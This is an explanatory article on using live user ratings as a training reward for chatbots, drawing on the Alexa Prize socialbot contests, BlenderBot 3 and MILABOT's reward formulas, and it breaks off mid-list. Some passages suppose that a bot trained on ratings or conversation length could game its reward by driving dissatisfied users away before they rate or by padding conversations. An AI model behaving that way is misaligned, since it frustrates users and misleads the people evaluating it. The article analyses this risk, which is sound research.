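# Live user ratings as a reward for chatbots: the Alexa Prize and BlenderBot

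## What were the Alexa Prize and BlenderBot, and how could users rate them?

The Alexa Prize is a series of university competitions that Amazon announced in September 2016. Its first contest, the Socialbot Grand Challenge, invited student teams to build "socialbots", chatbots that hold spoken conversations through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. BlenderBot 3 is a text chatbot that Meta opened to the American public on a website in August 2022. Both projects offered experimental systems to "organic users", people who used them unpaid and for their own reasons. Rating was optional in both: Alexa users could give a whole conversation one to five stars, while BlenderBot users could give any single message a thumbs up or thumbs down.

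Researchers more commonly get such judgements by paying crowdworkers to rate a chatbot's messages according to written instructions. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, argue that paid judgements are hard to collect in large numbers and reflect the researchers' instructions more than what real users want. They also concede that unpaid members of the public may not care enough to give useful feedback, and that some will give bad feedback on purpose.

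### Talking to an anonymous socialbot

*Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) describes how users reached the bots in the first round of the Alexa Prize, in 2017. A user said "Alexa, let's chat" and heard a short message explaining that a university had built the bot and that saying "stop" would end the chat. Amazon's software then picked one of 15 competing bots at random. Every bot opened with "Hi, this is an Alexa Prize socialbot" and did not name its team, because Amazon didn't want a university's reputation to affect the ratings.

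Conversations were assigned to bots at random, but for much of the contest some bots were more likely to be chosen than others. In the early months the bots varied a lot in quality, and Amazon sent more conversations to those with higher average ratings so that fewer people would have a bad experience. In the semifinals, when the ratings counted towards a place in the final, every bot got an equal share of conversations.

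After the chat, the user was asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and answered aloud with a number from one to five. Amazon had planned on whole numbers, but many people said things like "three and a half", so it changed its software to accept fractions. During the semifinals, staff also transcribed every rating by hand to check it. After giving a rating, the user could add a comment, and Amazon passed ratings and comments to the socialbot's team every day. Users also heard closing messages that encouraged feedback, at first to help the university teams improve and, in the semifinals, to help choose the finalists.

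The question is about how much a person wants another conversation, not whether the bot got its facts right or the user learned anything new. Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018) give the same question for the second round in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, as do Gabriel, Liu and colleagues for the third in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*. The description had changed by the fifth round, when Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* defined the star rating as a measure of the user's "satisfaction with the conversation". The two are close, though a user can be satisfied with a conversation and not want another.

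### How ratings and judges decided the contest

For years, Amazon set the teams the same target of building a bot that could converse "coherently and engagingly" for 20 minutes and earn at least 4 out of 5. In 2017, the two bots with the highest average star ratings from the public went to the final automatically. Amazon chose a third finalist based on conversation statistics, a review of the teams' technical papers, and the opinions of more than a thousand employees who had volunteered as judges.

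In the final, judges replaced users as the raters. Khatri and colleagues describe the 2018 event, where one person talked to the bot while three others listened. Each listener signalled when the conversation stopped being coherent or engaging. Once two of the three had signalled, timing stopped and the judges gave their star ratings. The 20 minutes therefore measured how long a small panel stayed interested, which is a tougher test than how long one willing user will keep talking.

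Under the fifth round's rules, the public's star ratings carried little weight in the final. The two bots with the highest average public rating over the last 14 days of the semifinals qualified, and Amazon could add up to three more. The winner was the bot with the highest composite score, which was based mainly on the judges' ratings. Amazon could include the public average in that score, but only with the weight of a single judge. To earn the $1 million grand prize for its university, the winning team needed a composite score of 4.0 and conversations of at least 20 minutes in two thirds of cases.

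The same rules were meant to keep the ratings honest. Teams were barred from rating any socialbot, paying for ratings or swapping them with others. Amazon could throw out ratings that came from automated scripts or from one person with several accounts, and it could cap how many ratings from one user counted for a given bot.

No team had reached the target by 2020. Emory University's Emora came closest, winning the third round with 3.81 in the final against the runner-up's 3.17, according to Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020). The University of Washington's Sounding Board, which won in 2017, had also scored 3.17 in its final. The table below shows ratings from members of the public rather than finals scores. Its fourth-round figure comes from *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2022), which describes Stanford's bot, and its fifth-round figure comes from *Advancing Open Domain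 Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023).

| Round | Average of all bots in the semifinals | Another average from the same round | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.87 | 3.45 (the three finalists, late in the round) | Ram and colleagues |
| 2018 | 3.19 | 3.61 (late in the round) | Gabriel and colleagues; Khatri and colleagues |
| 2019–20 | 3.47 | 3.71 (best bot over seven days) | Gabriel and colleagues |
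| 2020–21 | – | 3.58 (the bot that came second) | *Neural Generation Meets Real People* |
| 2022–23 | – | 3.50 (best bot over seven days) | Johnston and colleagues |

The semifinal averages rose for three rounds. Johnston and colleagues report that ratings in the fifth round were lower across the board than in the fourth, even though the teams had much larger language models. They attribute the drop to higher expectations, since the public had by then used text chatbots built on such models. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the large models also made the bots slower to answer, which users disliked.

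Either way, star ratings from 2017 and 2023 are not directly comparable. Amazon had already faced this problem in 2018, and addressed it by giving a small share of users the previous year's winner, with updated data. All three new finalists beat it, the best by more than 5%. That is better evidence of progress than the yearly averages, because the users rating the old and new bots had the same expectations.

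The fifth round ended with a closed final on August 2, 2023. *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023) reports that GauchoChat, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, won and that its team received $250,000. In May 2025, Amazon's rules page still listed that round as current.

### Thumbs on a website

BlenderBot 3 was much bigger than the models available to the early socialbots. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Meta built it from OPT-175B, a language model it had already shared with researchers. BlenderBot 3 could search the internet before answering and keep notes on what a user had told it. Meta also ran a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version on the same site.

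The BlenderBot site was for adults in the United States. Visitors first saw a page describing the research and had to accept terms that let Meta release selected conversations for research, with identifying details removed. They could untick a box labelled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research" if they did not want a particular conversation recorded. They then saw an ordinary messaging screen, with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beside each of the bot's messages.

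A thumb up ended the matter. A thumb down opened a menu asking what was wrong:

- off topic, or ignoring the user
- nonsensical or incorrect
- rude or inappropriate
- looks like spam or advertising
- some other reason

After the user picked a reason, the bot replied with a ready-made apology, sometimes with a question about what it could have done better. Users who answered gave Meta a criticism in their own words. The design collected far more detail about failures than about successes, because users were not asked to explain a thumbs up, which could mean that a message was funny, correct or merely kind.

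A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is less fine-grained than the Alexa star rating, but it applies to a single message. If a user gives a ten-minute conversation three stars out of five, the rating doesn't show which of the bot's replies raised it and which lowered it.

The full title of the BlenderBot 3 report describes an agent that "continually" learns. According to a footnote to the title, training happens in large batches, so the model does not change while people are talking to it. Shuster and colleagues committed to publishing the conversations of consenting users and new versions of the model trained on them. Meta developed the successor model, BlenderBot 3x, as a result of that plan.

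### From a rating to a reward

Four machine learning terms help explain how ratings can affect a chatbot, and a café can illustrate them. Suppose the owner asks customers to rate their coffee with stars as they leave. The barista's habits, such as how hot to serve the milk and when to start a conversation, are the *policy*, which determines what the barista does next. The stars are the *reward*, the number the owner wants to increase. Most customers leave without rating anything, so the owner studies the cups that were rated and learns to predict how many stars the others would have received. Her method of predicting ratings is a *reward model*. To find out whether a new blend is better, she can run an *A/B test*, in which she tosses a coin for each customer to decide which blend to serve, then compares the stars. She chooses at random because if she served the new blend only on sunny days,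 she would partly be measuring the effect of the weather.

A chatbot's policy is the part that decides what to say next. Reinforcement learning, the standard method for improving the policy by reward, adjusts it over many conversations so that choices followed by high reward become more likely. A reward model predicts human ratings so that training can continue without a person rating every reply, but its predictions have to be good. In an early attempt in 2017, Amazon trained a model on 60,000 rated conversations to predict their star ratings. The typical error was 1.3 stars on a five-star scale, and the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.352. Ram and colleagues call that correlation strong, which overstates it. They did not use the model to judge the contest.

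People can put the same rating to quite different uses, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

Only the Alexa Prize used ratings to choose winners. A plain average is unreliable for ranking bots, and by the fifth round Amazon had added a second method. To compare two bots, Johnston and colleagues took only the users who had rated both, counted how many rated the first one higher, and checked whether that count differed from what a fair coin would produce. Because this method compares ratings from the same user, it doesn't matter if some users rate more generously than others.

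**Both projects used ratings to guide their engineers.** From 2018 Amazon gave the teams a toolkit with built-in A/B testing, so that a team could send users to two versions of its bot and see which got more stars. Interpreting the results still took judgement. The team behind a bot called Iris tested personalised topic suggestions, and Khatri and colleagues cite the study in favour of personalisation. Returning users did rate the bot far higher with the suggestions (4.02 from 360 users, against 2.80 from 52 without them), but new users rated it lower with them (3.22 from 2,161 users, against 3.65 from 178). Averaged across all users, the bot scored about 3.33 with suggestions and 3.46 without, so an engineer looking only at the overall average would have dropped the feature.

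Meta also compared how often the public liked messages from its large and small models. It had collected the two sets of ratings at different times rather than in an A/B test, and Shuster and colleagues warn that the figures may not be comparable.

Using ratings as a training reward changes the chatbot's behaviour directly. When ratings only guide engineers, a person can decide that a popular trick is a bad idea. Training has no such check unless somebody adds one. Amazon let the Alexa Prize teams decide whether to train on ratings, and many ranked their bots' possible replies with hand-written rules. Others used the ratings for training. The team behind Alana trained a model on them to score candidate replies, and combined it with a second scorer built on hand-picked features. MILABOT used reinforcement learning to choose each reply, with users' ratings of whole conversations as the reward.

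The BlenderBot 3 model that went online in August 2022 had learned from feedback given by crowdworkers in a controlled study. Meta mainly used their corrections to particular steps, such as a better search query. It could not use the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for training until the site had collected enough of them.

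## Who leaves a rating, and what does it measure?

### How many people answered

The best count of rated conversations from the Alexa Prize comes from Sounding Board, the 2017 winner. Between November 24 and December 24 of that year, the bot held 160,210 conversations of three or more turns. Users rated 43% of them, so more than half ended without a star rating (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018, *Sounding Board*). *Building a Socialbot*, a talk by Ostendorf, one of the team's faculty advisors, gives 43% as the share of users who declined to rate. That seems to be a slip, because Fang's doctoral thesis on the same bot, *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2019), reports 68,453 rated conversations, which is 43% of the total.

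The ratings users left averaged 3.65 on a scale from one to five. They spread widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 1.40. Of the rated conversations, 40% got a five and 23% got a one or a two.

Ratings may have been less common for other bots. Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, studied Athena, a bot from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and put the share of users who leave a rating at about 20%. They counted users, whereas the Sounding Board team counted conversations and excluded the shortest, so the two figures don't show a decline.

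*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the BlenderBot 3 site's first three and a half months. It found that 31% of users left at least one thumb up or down, and 19% of conversations contained one. But fewer than 5% of the bot's about 2.8 million messages received either. This last figure matters most for training, because each thumb applies to only one message.

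Some users who left ratings had never meant to talk to a chatbot. *Athena 2.0* (2021), the Santa Cruz team's description of its bot, reports that users often started a conversation by accident and left after a turn or two. Walker and colleagues found 5,000 conversations that contained only the bot's greeting, all rated 1. They dropped every conversation with fewer than five exchanges (an exchange is one message from each side), reasoning that nobody could judge the bot that early.

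That's sensible, but it can noticeably change the average. The 32,235 conversations they kept for their models averaged 3.7 stars, and adding 5,000 one-star conversations would lower the average to 3.3. Teams differed in which conversations they kept, which is another reason to be careful when comparing their published averages.

### Why silence is not random

Amazon hid the bots' names and chose among them at random to get what Ram and colleagues call "unbiased ratings". Random assignment gives every bot a similar mix of users, but it doesn't affect which of those users leave a rating at the end. If the people who leave a rating differ from those who don't, the average suffers from *selection bias*.

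*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes MILABOT, a bot that learned from star ratings by reinforcement learning. The paper acknowledges that ignoring unrated conversations biased the evaluation. It suggests that people who left no rating were probably dissatisfied, or had wanted something else from Alexa, such as music, a game or a quiz. The team couldn't confirm this with people who had already gone, but it is plausible, since a person who says "stop" in irritation is unlikely to stay to give a rating.

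An invented example shows how much this could distort the ratings. Suppose happy users would give a conversation four stars and unhappy users would give it two. A hundred people talk to each of two bots, A and B. Everyone who talks to Bot A leaves a rating, but most of Bot B's unhappy users don't.

| Illustration | Happy users (4 stars) | Unhappy users (2 stars) | Unhappy users who rate | Average of the ratings | Average if everyone had rated |
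|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Bot B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 3.33 | 2.80 |

Bot B pleased fewer people but got the higher score. A low response rate alone would not cause this. If only one user in ten left a rating, and happy and unhappy users were equally likely to do so, the average would be noisier but not systematically wrong. The systematic error equals the covariance between users' opinions and their probability of rating, divided by the overall response rate. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For Bot B, the error is 0.32 divided by 0.6, or 0.53 stars, which is the gap between 2.80 and 3.33.

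The ranking of the bots is wrong only because Bot A's unhappy users rate more often than Bot B's. If only a third of Bot A's unhappy users had rated, as with Bot B, A would have scored 3.5 and kept its lead. Both scores would have been too high, but in the right order. A team running an A/B test can therefore look for signs of this problem by comparing the share of users who rate each version. In the example those shares are 100% and 60%, a gap large enough to cast doubt on the star ratings.

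The problem gets worse when ratings serve as a training reward. A bot that learns only from rated conversations can raise its average reward by pleasing people or by driving dissatisfied people away before they are asked for a rating. None of the Alexa Prize teams discussed here reported a bot that had learned to drive people away, but they couldn't easily have noticed, because the two methods can't be told apart from the ratings alone.

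With BlenderBot 3 the bias seems to have gone the other way, toward negative feedback. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge a sample of messages that had received no thumbs up or down, and the crowdworkers called 82.5% of them good. If users had picked messages to rate at random and judged them by the crowdworkers' standards, thumbs up would have outnumbered thumbs down by almost five to one, but the two were nearly even.

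Part of the explanation is that users were harsher than crowdworkers, but users also seem to have rated bad messages more often than good ones. When the crowdworkers' judgments of liked and disliked messages are weighted by how common each kind was, roughly 70% of the messages with a thumbs up or down count as good, compared with 82.5% of the rest. This fits the design, since an annoyed BlenderBot user could complain on the spot, while an annoyed Alexa user had to wait until the conversation was over. Whether volunteers' ratings make a chatbot look better than it is depends on when they can complain and how much effort it takes.

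### Agreeable people give more stars

Even if every user left a rating, the ratings would still depend partly on the person giving them. To test this, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues at Amazon wrote a short story with personality questions hidden in it and had an experimental chatbot offer it to 760 users, as reported in *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*. At one point, the bot described seeing a person who looked sad and asked whether the user would have gone over to them. The story followed a fixed script, so everyone who finished it heard the same thing.

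The researchers first tried the story on about 100 crowdworkers, who also filled in a standard personality questionnaire. They measured how well the two matched using R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that a model can account for using another. An R² of 0 means the model is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The match was good for extraversion, with an R² of 0.67. It was weaker for agreeableness (roughly, how kind and cooperative a person is), at 0.32, which isn't surprising, since the story contained only two questions about agreeableness.

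Of the 760 users, 532 agreed to hear the story and 307 rated their conversation afterwards. 233 people did both, and 195 of them gave answers clear enough to score. Among these 195, more agreeable people gave higher ratings, and the link was statistically significant (p = 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in fifty). More extraverted people also tended to give higher ratings, but that result could more easily have been chance (p = 0.098).

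Papangelis and colleagues think agreeable people rate more generously, though they accept that such people may also have had better conversations. Either way, the effect is modest, since the two traits together explained 4.5% of the variation in ratings.

A larger analysis by Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Sounding Board asked some of its users personality questions during the chat, and those who scored as extraverted, agreeable or open to new experiences tended to rate it higher. The correlation with extraversion was about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fang and colleagues advise treating this result with caution because people answer a chatbot's quiz questions carelessly.

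The Amazon study also provides rare real data on selection bias. Users who agreed to hear the story were more likely to rate the conversation than those who declined (44% versus 32%), and they gave higher ratings on average (3.63 versus 3.00).

The 307 ratings average about 3.48. If everyone had rated, and the non-raters in each group had given the same average score as the raters, the overall average would have been only slightly lower, at 3.44. But this calculation corrects only for whether people wanted a story. If the non-raters were unhappier than the raters within each group, as the MILABOT team suspected, the true average would be lower still, and the study can't be used to check this.

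The same kind of self-selection can make a new feature look better than it is. *The Wizard of Curiosities* (2023) describes a test from the TaskBot Challenge, a sister contest for bots that help people with practical tasks. One version of the bot offered users fun facts along the way, and the other did not. The 526 conversations in which users accepted at least one fun fact averaged 3.94 stars, against 3.62 for the 299 conversations with the plain version. That 0.32-star difference can't be credited to the fun facts alone, because the first group includes only people who accepted one, while the plain version's users include people who would have declined. The 211 conversations in which users were offered fun facts but accepted none averaged 3.55 stars. Including them lowers the fun-fact version's average to 3.83 and the difference to 0.21.

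### How many ratings a fair test needs

Whether a difference of 0.21 stars means anything depends on how many ratings lie behind it. Suppose, as a second illustration, that a team wants to know whether a new version of its bot is better by 0.1 stars, and that ratings spread as widely as Sounding Board's did. The standard formula for the number of ratings per version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

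where s is the standard deviation and d is the difference the team hopes to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With s = 1.40 and d = 0.1, the answer is about 3,100 ratings for each version.

Since many users don't rate, the team needs more conversations than ratings. It would need about 7,200 conversations per version at Sounding Board's response rate, and more than 15,000 if only 20% of conversations got a rating. Sounding Board received over 2,000 ratings a day during the month that Fang and colleagues studied, so the test would have taken it about three days. A bot with a tenth of the traffic would have needed a month. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as long.

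By the same formula, the fun-fact test needed about 700 ratings per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.21, assuming that ratings of that bot varied about as much as Sounding Board's. It had 737 conversations with the feature and 299 without, so it was rather small for detecting a difference of that size.

Collecting more ratings reduces only noise. Bot B in the first illustration would still score 3.33 after a million ratings, because the same kinds of people would keep leaving without rating it.

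A long test also causes problems because the audience changes. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018), different kinds of people used Alexa at different hours, on different days of the week and during holidays, and their expectations shifted as they met rival socialbots. To account for the changing mix of users, the MILABOT team ran all the versions it wanted to compare at the same time. It also discarded ratings from returning users, reasoning that people who had enjoyed an earlier chat would tend to rate the next one highly.

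MILABOT's rule of counting only first-time users makes the comparison cleaner but narrower, since the result applies only to those users. When the Iris team tested personalised topics, returning users liked the feature and new users didn't. A team following MILABOT's rule would have seen only the new users' response.

### Can anyone guess a rating from the conversation?

If a star rating mostly reflected how a conversation went, someone who listened to the conversation should be able to guess the rating. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020) tested this at Amazon in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, using 952 rated Alexa Prize conversations. At least three annotators listened to each thing the user said and scored how excited, positive and satisfied the user sounded. For 929 of the conversations, they also estimated the user's overall satisfaction.

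The correlation between these estimates and the users' own ratings was 0.22. When Kim and colleagues looked only at ratings below two or above four, it rose to just 0.27. So people who had heard the user's tone of voice often couldn't tell whether the user had given a very high or very low rating.

The average score for how satisfied the user sounded predicted ratings slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28. How excited the user sounded barely correlated with ratings (0.04), perhaps because both joy and anger make people excited. Kim and colleagues then trained a model to estimate these qualities from the user's words and voice, and used its estimates to predict ratings for another 6,308 conversations. The best correlation was 0.24.

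These results suggest that paying people to rate the conversations users left unrated would not do much to correct selection bias. Outsiders can say whether they think a conversation went well, but their opinion is a poor substitute for the user's missing star rating.

Fang labelled each turn in Sounding Board's rated conversations by what the user or the bot was doing, such as accepting a topic, rejecting one or asking a question. He then trained models to predict the rating from these labels and from the words themselves. The best models reached an R² of only 0.10. What the user said and did predicted the rating better than what the bot did, and adding information about the bot and its topics did not improve the predictions. The best single predictor was the share of turns in which the user went along with the conversation without complaint. Its correlation with the rating was 0.24.

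The Athena team adapted an older method, PARADISE, a framework for evaluating dialogue systems that dates from when most of them did jobs such as booking travel. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) explains that PARADISE predicts users' satisfaction from things a computer can count, such as whether the user completed the task and how much trouble it took. A socialbot has no task to complete, so Walker and colleagues counted other things, including compliments, complaints, abuse, requests to repeat something and the time spent on each topic. They trained several kinds of model on about 26,000 rated conversations and tested them on about 3,200 others.

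Walker and colleagues' best model explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.136). They had expected better with so much data. They blame the subjectivity of the ratings, and mention that they couldn't tell how often Alexa had transcribed the user's speech incorrectly. They also couldn't adjust for generous and harsh raters, because Amazon assigned users to bots at random and Athena rarely got the same user twice.

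Some of the other 86% of the variation may be real satisfaction that nobody else can observe. Users know things that a transcript doesn't contain, such as what they were hoping for, whether they were bored before they started, and whether they found a joke funny. Some of the variation may also be habit or a slip of the tongue. To separate these, researchers would need to have the same people rate the same conversation twice, or have each person rate many conversations, and none of these studies did that.

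The distinction matters less for training than one might expect, because a reward model's only input is the conversation, and it can't learn any part of the rating that comes from elsewhere. It may also fail to predict ratings from a new audience. The survey describes a PARADISE model that researchers fitted to conversations with novices, and it failed to predict scores from experienced users of the same system. The same could happen with the Alexa Prize, because Alexa users gained experience with chatbots from one year of the contest to the next.

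### Length as a substitute for stars

Walker and colleagues predicted the length of a conversation much more accurately than its rating. Using only features that any socialbot could supply, their best model reached an R² of 0.865 for length, against 0.136 for ratings. They suggest that length "may be a more reliable measure for automatic training of dialogue systems".

Conversation length has some advantages over ratings. Every conversation has a length, so there are no missing answers and none of the selection bias described above. Length also doesn't depend on whether a user considers three stars good or bad. Walker and colleagues argue that Alexa users are volunteers who can stop whenever they like, so they only talk for long if they're enjoying themselves. They also cite work by Shalyminov and colleagues in which length did as well as ratings as a signal for reinforcement learning. Length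 and ratings can also improve together. In a 22-day A/B test reported in *Athena 2.0*, one version of the bot got significantly better ratings and held conversations about 9% longer.

But the comparison of 0.865 with 0.136 shows only that length is easier to predict. It doesn't show that length is a good measure of a conversation's quality, so it doesn't support the conclusion that Walker and colleagues draw from it. A supermarket could probably predict very accurately how long its customers will stand in line, but that time would be a poor measure of how much they like the shop.

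The prediction may also be less impressive than it looks. Walker and colleagues used proportions instead of counts so that a model couldn't infer a conversation's length from its inputs. But proportions can reveal length too. One compliment is a tenth of a ten-exchange conversation and a fortieth of a forty-exchange one, so a model can infer from a very small proportion that the conversation was long. Walker and colleagues checked by removing up to three features at a time, and the prediction stayed good, but the features left in could still have revealed the length. A simple linear model, which would have trouble inferring length this way, reached an R² of only 0.18 on these features. This doesn't prove that the better models relied on length, since they might have found real patterns that a linear model misses.

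Conversation length correlates only weakly with star ratings. Walker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.134, and Fang and colleagues found 0.14 for Sounding Board, so length accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings. Rewarding a chatbot for long conversations therefore trains it for something different than rewarding it for high ratings.

Walker and colleagues describe two conversations between Athena and students at their university, each 41 exchanges long. In one, the student talked happily about superheroes and gave five stars. In the other, the bot listed facts about the cast and director of *Black Panther* to a student who had never seen it, twice answered "i don't care", and gave one star. A reward based on length would score the two conversations equally.

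Fang and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They compared Sounding Board conversations of 36 to 50 turns that were rated five stars with others in that range rated one or two. Users were engaged in 62.5% of the topics in the five-star conversations and 28.6% in the low-rated ones. The unhappy users stayed about as long, even though the bot went from topic to topic and found few they liked.

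In his thesis, Fang warns that judging conversations by length alone could encourage redundant responses that users find annoying. A bot can prolong a conversation by asking people to repeat themselves, checking whether they want to continue or taking four turns to deliver one fact. An engineer can spot and remove such padding, but reinforcement learning with length as the reward would reinforce it as long as it kept people talking.

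Finding out which measure is better requires comparing both with a third. Fang came close to doing this when he gave crowdworkers 500 pairs of excerpts from Sounding Board's conversations, each covering one topic, and asked in which excerpt the user seemed to be having a better time. The number of turns had a correlation of only 0.08 with their choices, partly because Fang had matched the excerpts for length to within five user turns. In the 250 pairs that came from different conversations, the users' own star ratings of those conversations had a correlation of 0.05 with the crowdworkers' choices. A star rating covers the whole conversation, and it contained almost no information about which parts had gone well.

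## How did an Alexa Prize team turn star ratings into a reward?

Users rated whole conversations, but a socialbot chooses one reply at a time, so a team that wants to train on star ratings has to decide how much of each rating to assign to each reply. In 2017, the MILABOT team at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms tried several methods and compared them on live Alexa users. Its technical report, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, gives the formulas, so readers can work out what each method rewarded.

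### Choosing among 22 replies

MILABOT contained 22 "response models", programs that each proposed a reply in a different way. Alicebot filled in templates. Elizabot, based on a program from the 1960s, mostly turned the user's words into personal questions. Evibot sent questions to Amazon's question-answering service. Other models looked up facts, found comments by Reddit users or *Washington Post* readers, or composed new sentences.

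The proposals varied a lot in quality. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, Alicebot suggested "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits." Another model gave the names for male and female rabbits, and a third, which drew on Reddit, suggested "bye doggie".

A few replies, such as the answer to "What is your name?", took priority over all others. Otherwise, the bot used its policy, a neural network that scored each proposed reply using 1,458 features of the conversation and the reply, such as how many words they shared. The bot then sent the reply with the highest score. The network had to finish within 150 milliseconds because the team feared that a slow bot would annoy people.

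Training the policy changed only which response MILABOT chose, so it could not learn to say anything that none of its 22 models had proposed, whatever the reward.

### Starting with crowdworkers

The team first trained the network on crowdworkers' judgements. Crowdworkers saw the last few messages of real conversations, each with four possible replies, and labelled every reply from 1 (inappropriate or senseless) to 5 (excellent), producing 199,678 labels. The network learned to estimate the probability that a reply would get each label, and the reply's score was the average of the labels, weighted by those probabilities. A reply with an even chance of getting a 3 or a 4 would score 3.5.

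The team then adjusted some labels by hand. Crowdworkers often gave high marks to generic replies, which are acceptable once but tiresome when a bot keeps using them. For four response models that mostly produced such replies, including Alicebot and Elizabot, the team lowered every 5 to a 4. It also took a point off any reply containing only very common words. The final labels therefore reflected both the crowdworkers' opinions and the team's view that bland replies are bad.

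The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with crowdworkers' scores that the team had held back from training. The replies it chose averaged 2.63, compared with 2.25 for a simple hand-written rule that took Evibot's answer if there was one and Alicebot's reply otherwise. But crowdworkers had rated about 46% of the network's choices poor or very poor.

Crowdworkers had judged single replies in conversations they weren't part of, so their labels might not match what Alexa users wanted. The MILABOT team describes the choice between these labels and users' star ratings as a trade-off between bias and variance. The labels were plentiful and fairly consistent, but they were biased because they didn't measure what the team cared about. The star ratings did, but the team had only a few thousand of them, and they were noisy because much besides the bot's replies affected each one.

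### Predicting the stars

One way to use the stars was to train a reward model on them. The team fit the model on 3,255 rated conversations and tested it on another 1,085. The model was a linear regression, which predicts a rating by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding the results. Its 23 features included the predicted crowdworker labels, the length of the reply, whether the user's last message sounded negative or confused, and how long the conversation had lasted.

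The model had to predict a rating from a single reply and the conversation up to that point. Since users had not rated single replies, the team gave each reply the rating of its whole conversation. It chose the weights that made this sum as small as possible:

Σ (g(h, a) − R)²

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the bot's reply, g(h, a) is the predicted rating and R is the rating the user gave at the end. The sum runs over every reply in every conversation.

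The model's predictions were barely better than always guessing the average rating. Its mean squared error on the test conversations was 0.96, about 3% lower than the 0.99 from guessing the average. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which measures how well the two rankings agree, was 0.19.

The team blames the small amount of data and the many things that affect a rating, from speech recognition errors to the user's mood. A user might also give a low rating to a conversation that had gone well until a single misunderstanding at the end.

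The team still trained two policies on the predictions. It made the first by adjusting the crowdworker-trained network so that its scores came closer to the predicted stars, and the second by using the predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Dividing one rating among many replies

The team also trained a policy on the actual star ratings using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE makes the replies in recorded conversations more likely, by an amount that depends on the reward. MILABOT's version was "off-policy", meaning it learned from conversations held by earlier versions of the bot. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, the team used more than 5,000 of these conversations, recorded between June 30 and July 24, 2017.

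REINFORCE needs a probability for each reply, so the team converted the network's scores into probabilities with a standard formula:

π(a | h) = exp(f(h, a) / λ) / Σ exp(f(h, a′) / λ)

Here f is the network's score, the sum runs over all the proposed replies a′, and λ controls how strongly the probabilities are weighted towards the highest-scoring reply. If λ is 1 and there are only two replies, with scores of 3 and 2, their probabilities are 73% and 27%.

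For each recorded reply, the algorithm then changes the network's parameters, θ, in proportion to

c × r × ∇ log π(a | h)

The last part is the change in θ that would make the reply more likely. The reward r determines how far to go in that direction, and c is an *importance weight*, which corrects for the fact that a different policy chose the reply:

c = π(a | h) / π_old(a | h)

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose a reply, the reply counts double.

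The exact weight would cover the whole conversation up to that reply, which means multiplying the ratios for all the turns so far. But this product can grow very quickly. If the new policy were twice as likely to choose each of ten replies in a row, the tenth would have a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a few conversations would dominate the training. The team therefore kept only the ratio for the current turn. This "truncated" weight is much more stable, but it doesn't account for the fact that a different policy would have led users into different conversations.

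The rating enters through r, the reward for a single turn:

- r = 0 if the user's next message is negative
- r = R / T otherwise

R is the star rating and T is the number of turns in the conversation. The team added the first line because it assumed that an angry response meant the bot had just said something inappropriate.

Because the star rating is divided by the number of turns, a short conversation with a low rating can earn more per reply than a long one with a high rating. If a user gives one star after two turns, each reply earns 0.5. If a user gives five stars after 50 turns, each reply earns only 0.1, the same as in a 10-turn conversation rated one star. This follows from the printed formula, though the MILABOT team doesn't remark on it.

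The longer conversation has more replies to learn from, but every conversation gets the same share of the training because the procedure picks a conversation at random and then one turn within it. The team did use the full ratings later, to choose among training settings. It estimated how well each resulting policy would do by adding the rewards for all the turns back together.

The short version of the report gives a simpler update, in which each reply earns the conversation's full rating, so the replies in the two conversations would earn 1 and 5. The longer report describes more specifically how the team trained the policy, and it uses R/T.

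Neither rule separates good replies from bad ones well within a conversation. A brilliant joke in a two-star conversation gets a smaller reward than a dull remark in a five-star conversation of the same length. With enough data this could average out, since good replies should turn up more often in good conversations, but 5,000 noisy ratings are not many for that. The alternative is to have people judge replies one by one. Amazon did some of this for the teams, and Ram and colleagues mention hundreds of thousands of exchanges that trained analysts had marked for correctness, coherence and interest.

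The reward is also never negative, because the lowest rating is one star. Under this formula, a badly rated reply still gets a small increase in probability, and it becomes less likely only if competing replies get larger increases. The team, however, says that a low rating produces a change close to zero or one that makes the reply less likely. A common remedy, which the printed formula doesn't include, is to subtract the average reward first so that below-average rewards make a reply less likely.

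### Practising on simulated conversations

The remaining method didn't use the stars as a reward at all. The team built a simulator in which the policy could practise, with the crowdworker-trained network as its judge. The simulator sorted users' messages into 60 types, according to what the user was doing (10 options, such as greeting the bot or rejecting a suggestion), whether the message was positive, neutral or negative, and whether it was generic. Each simulated turn had four steps:

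1. Start with a type of message.
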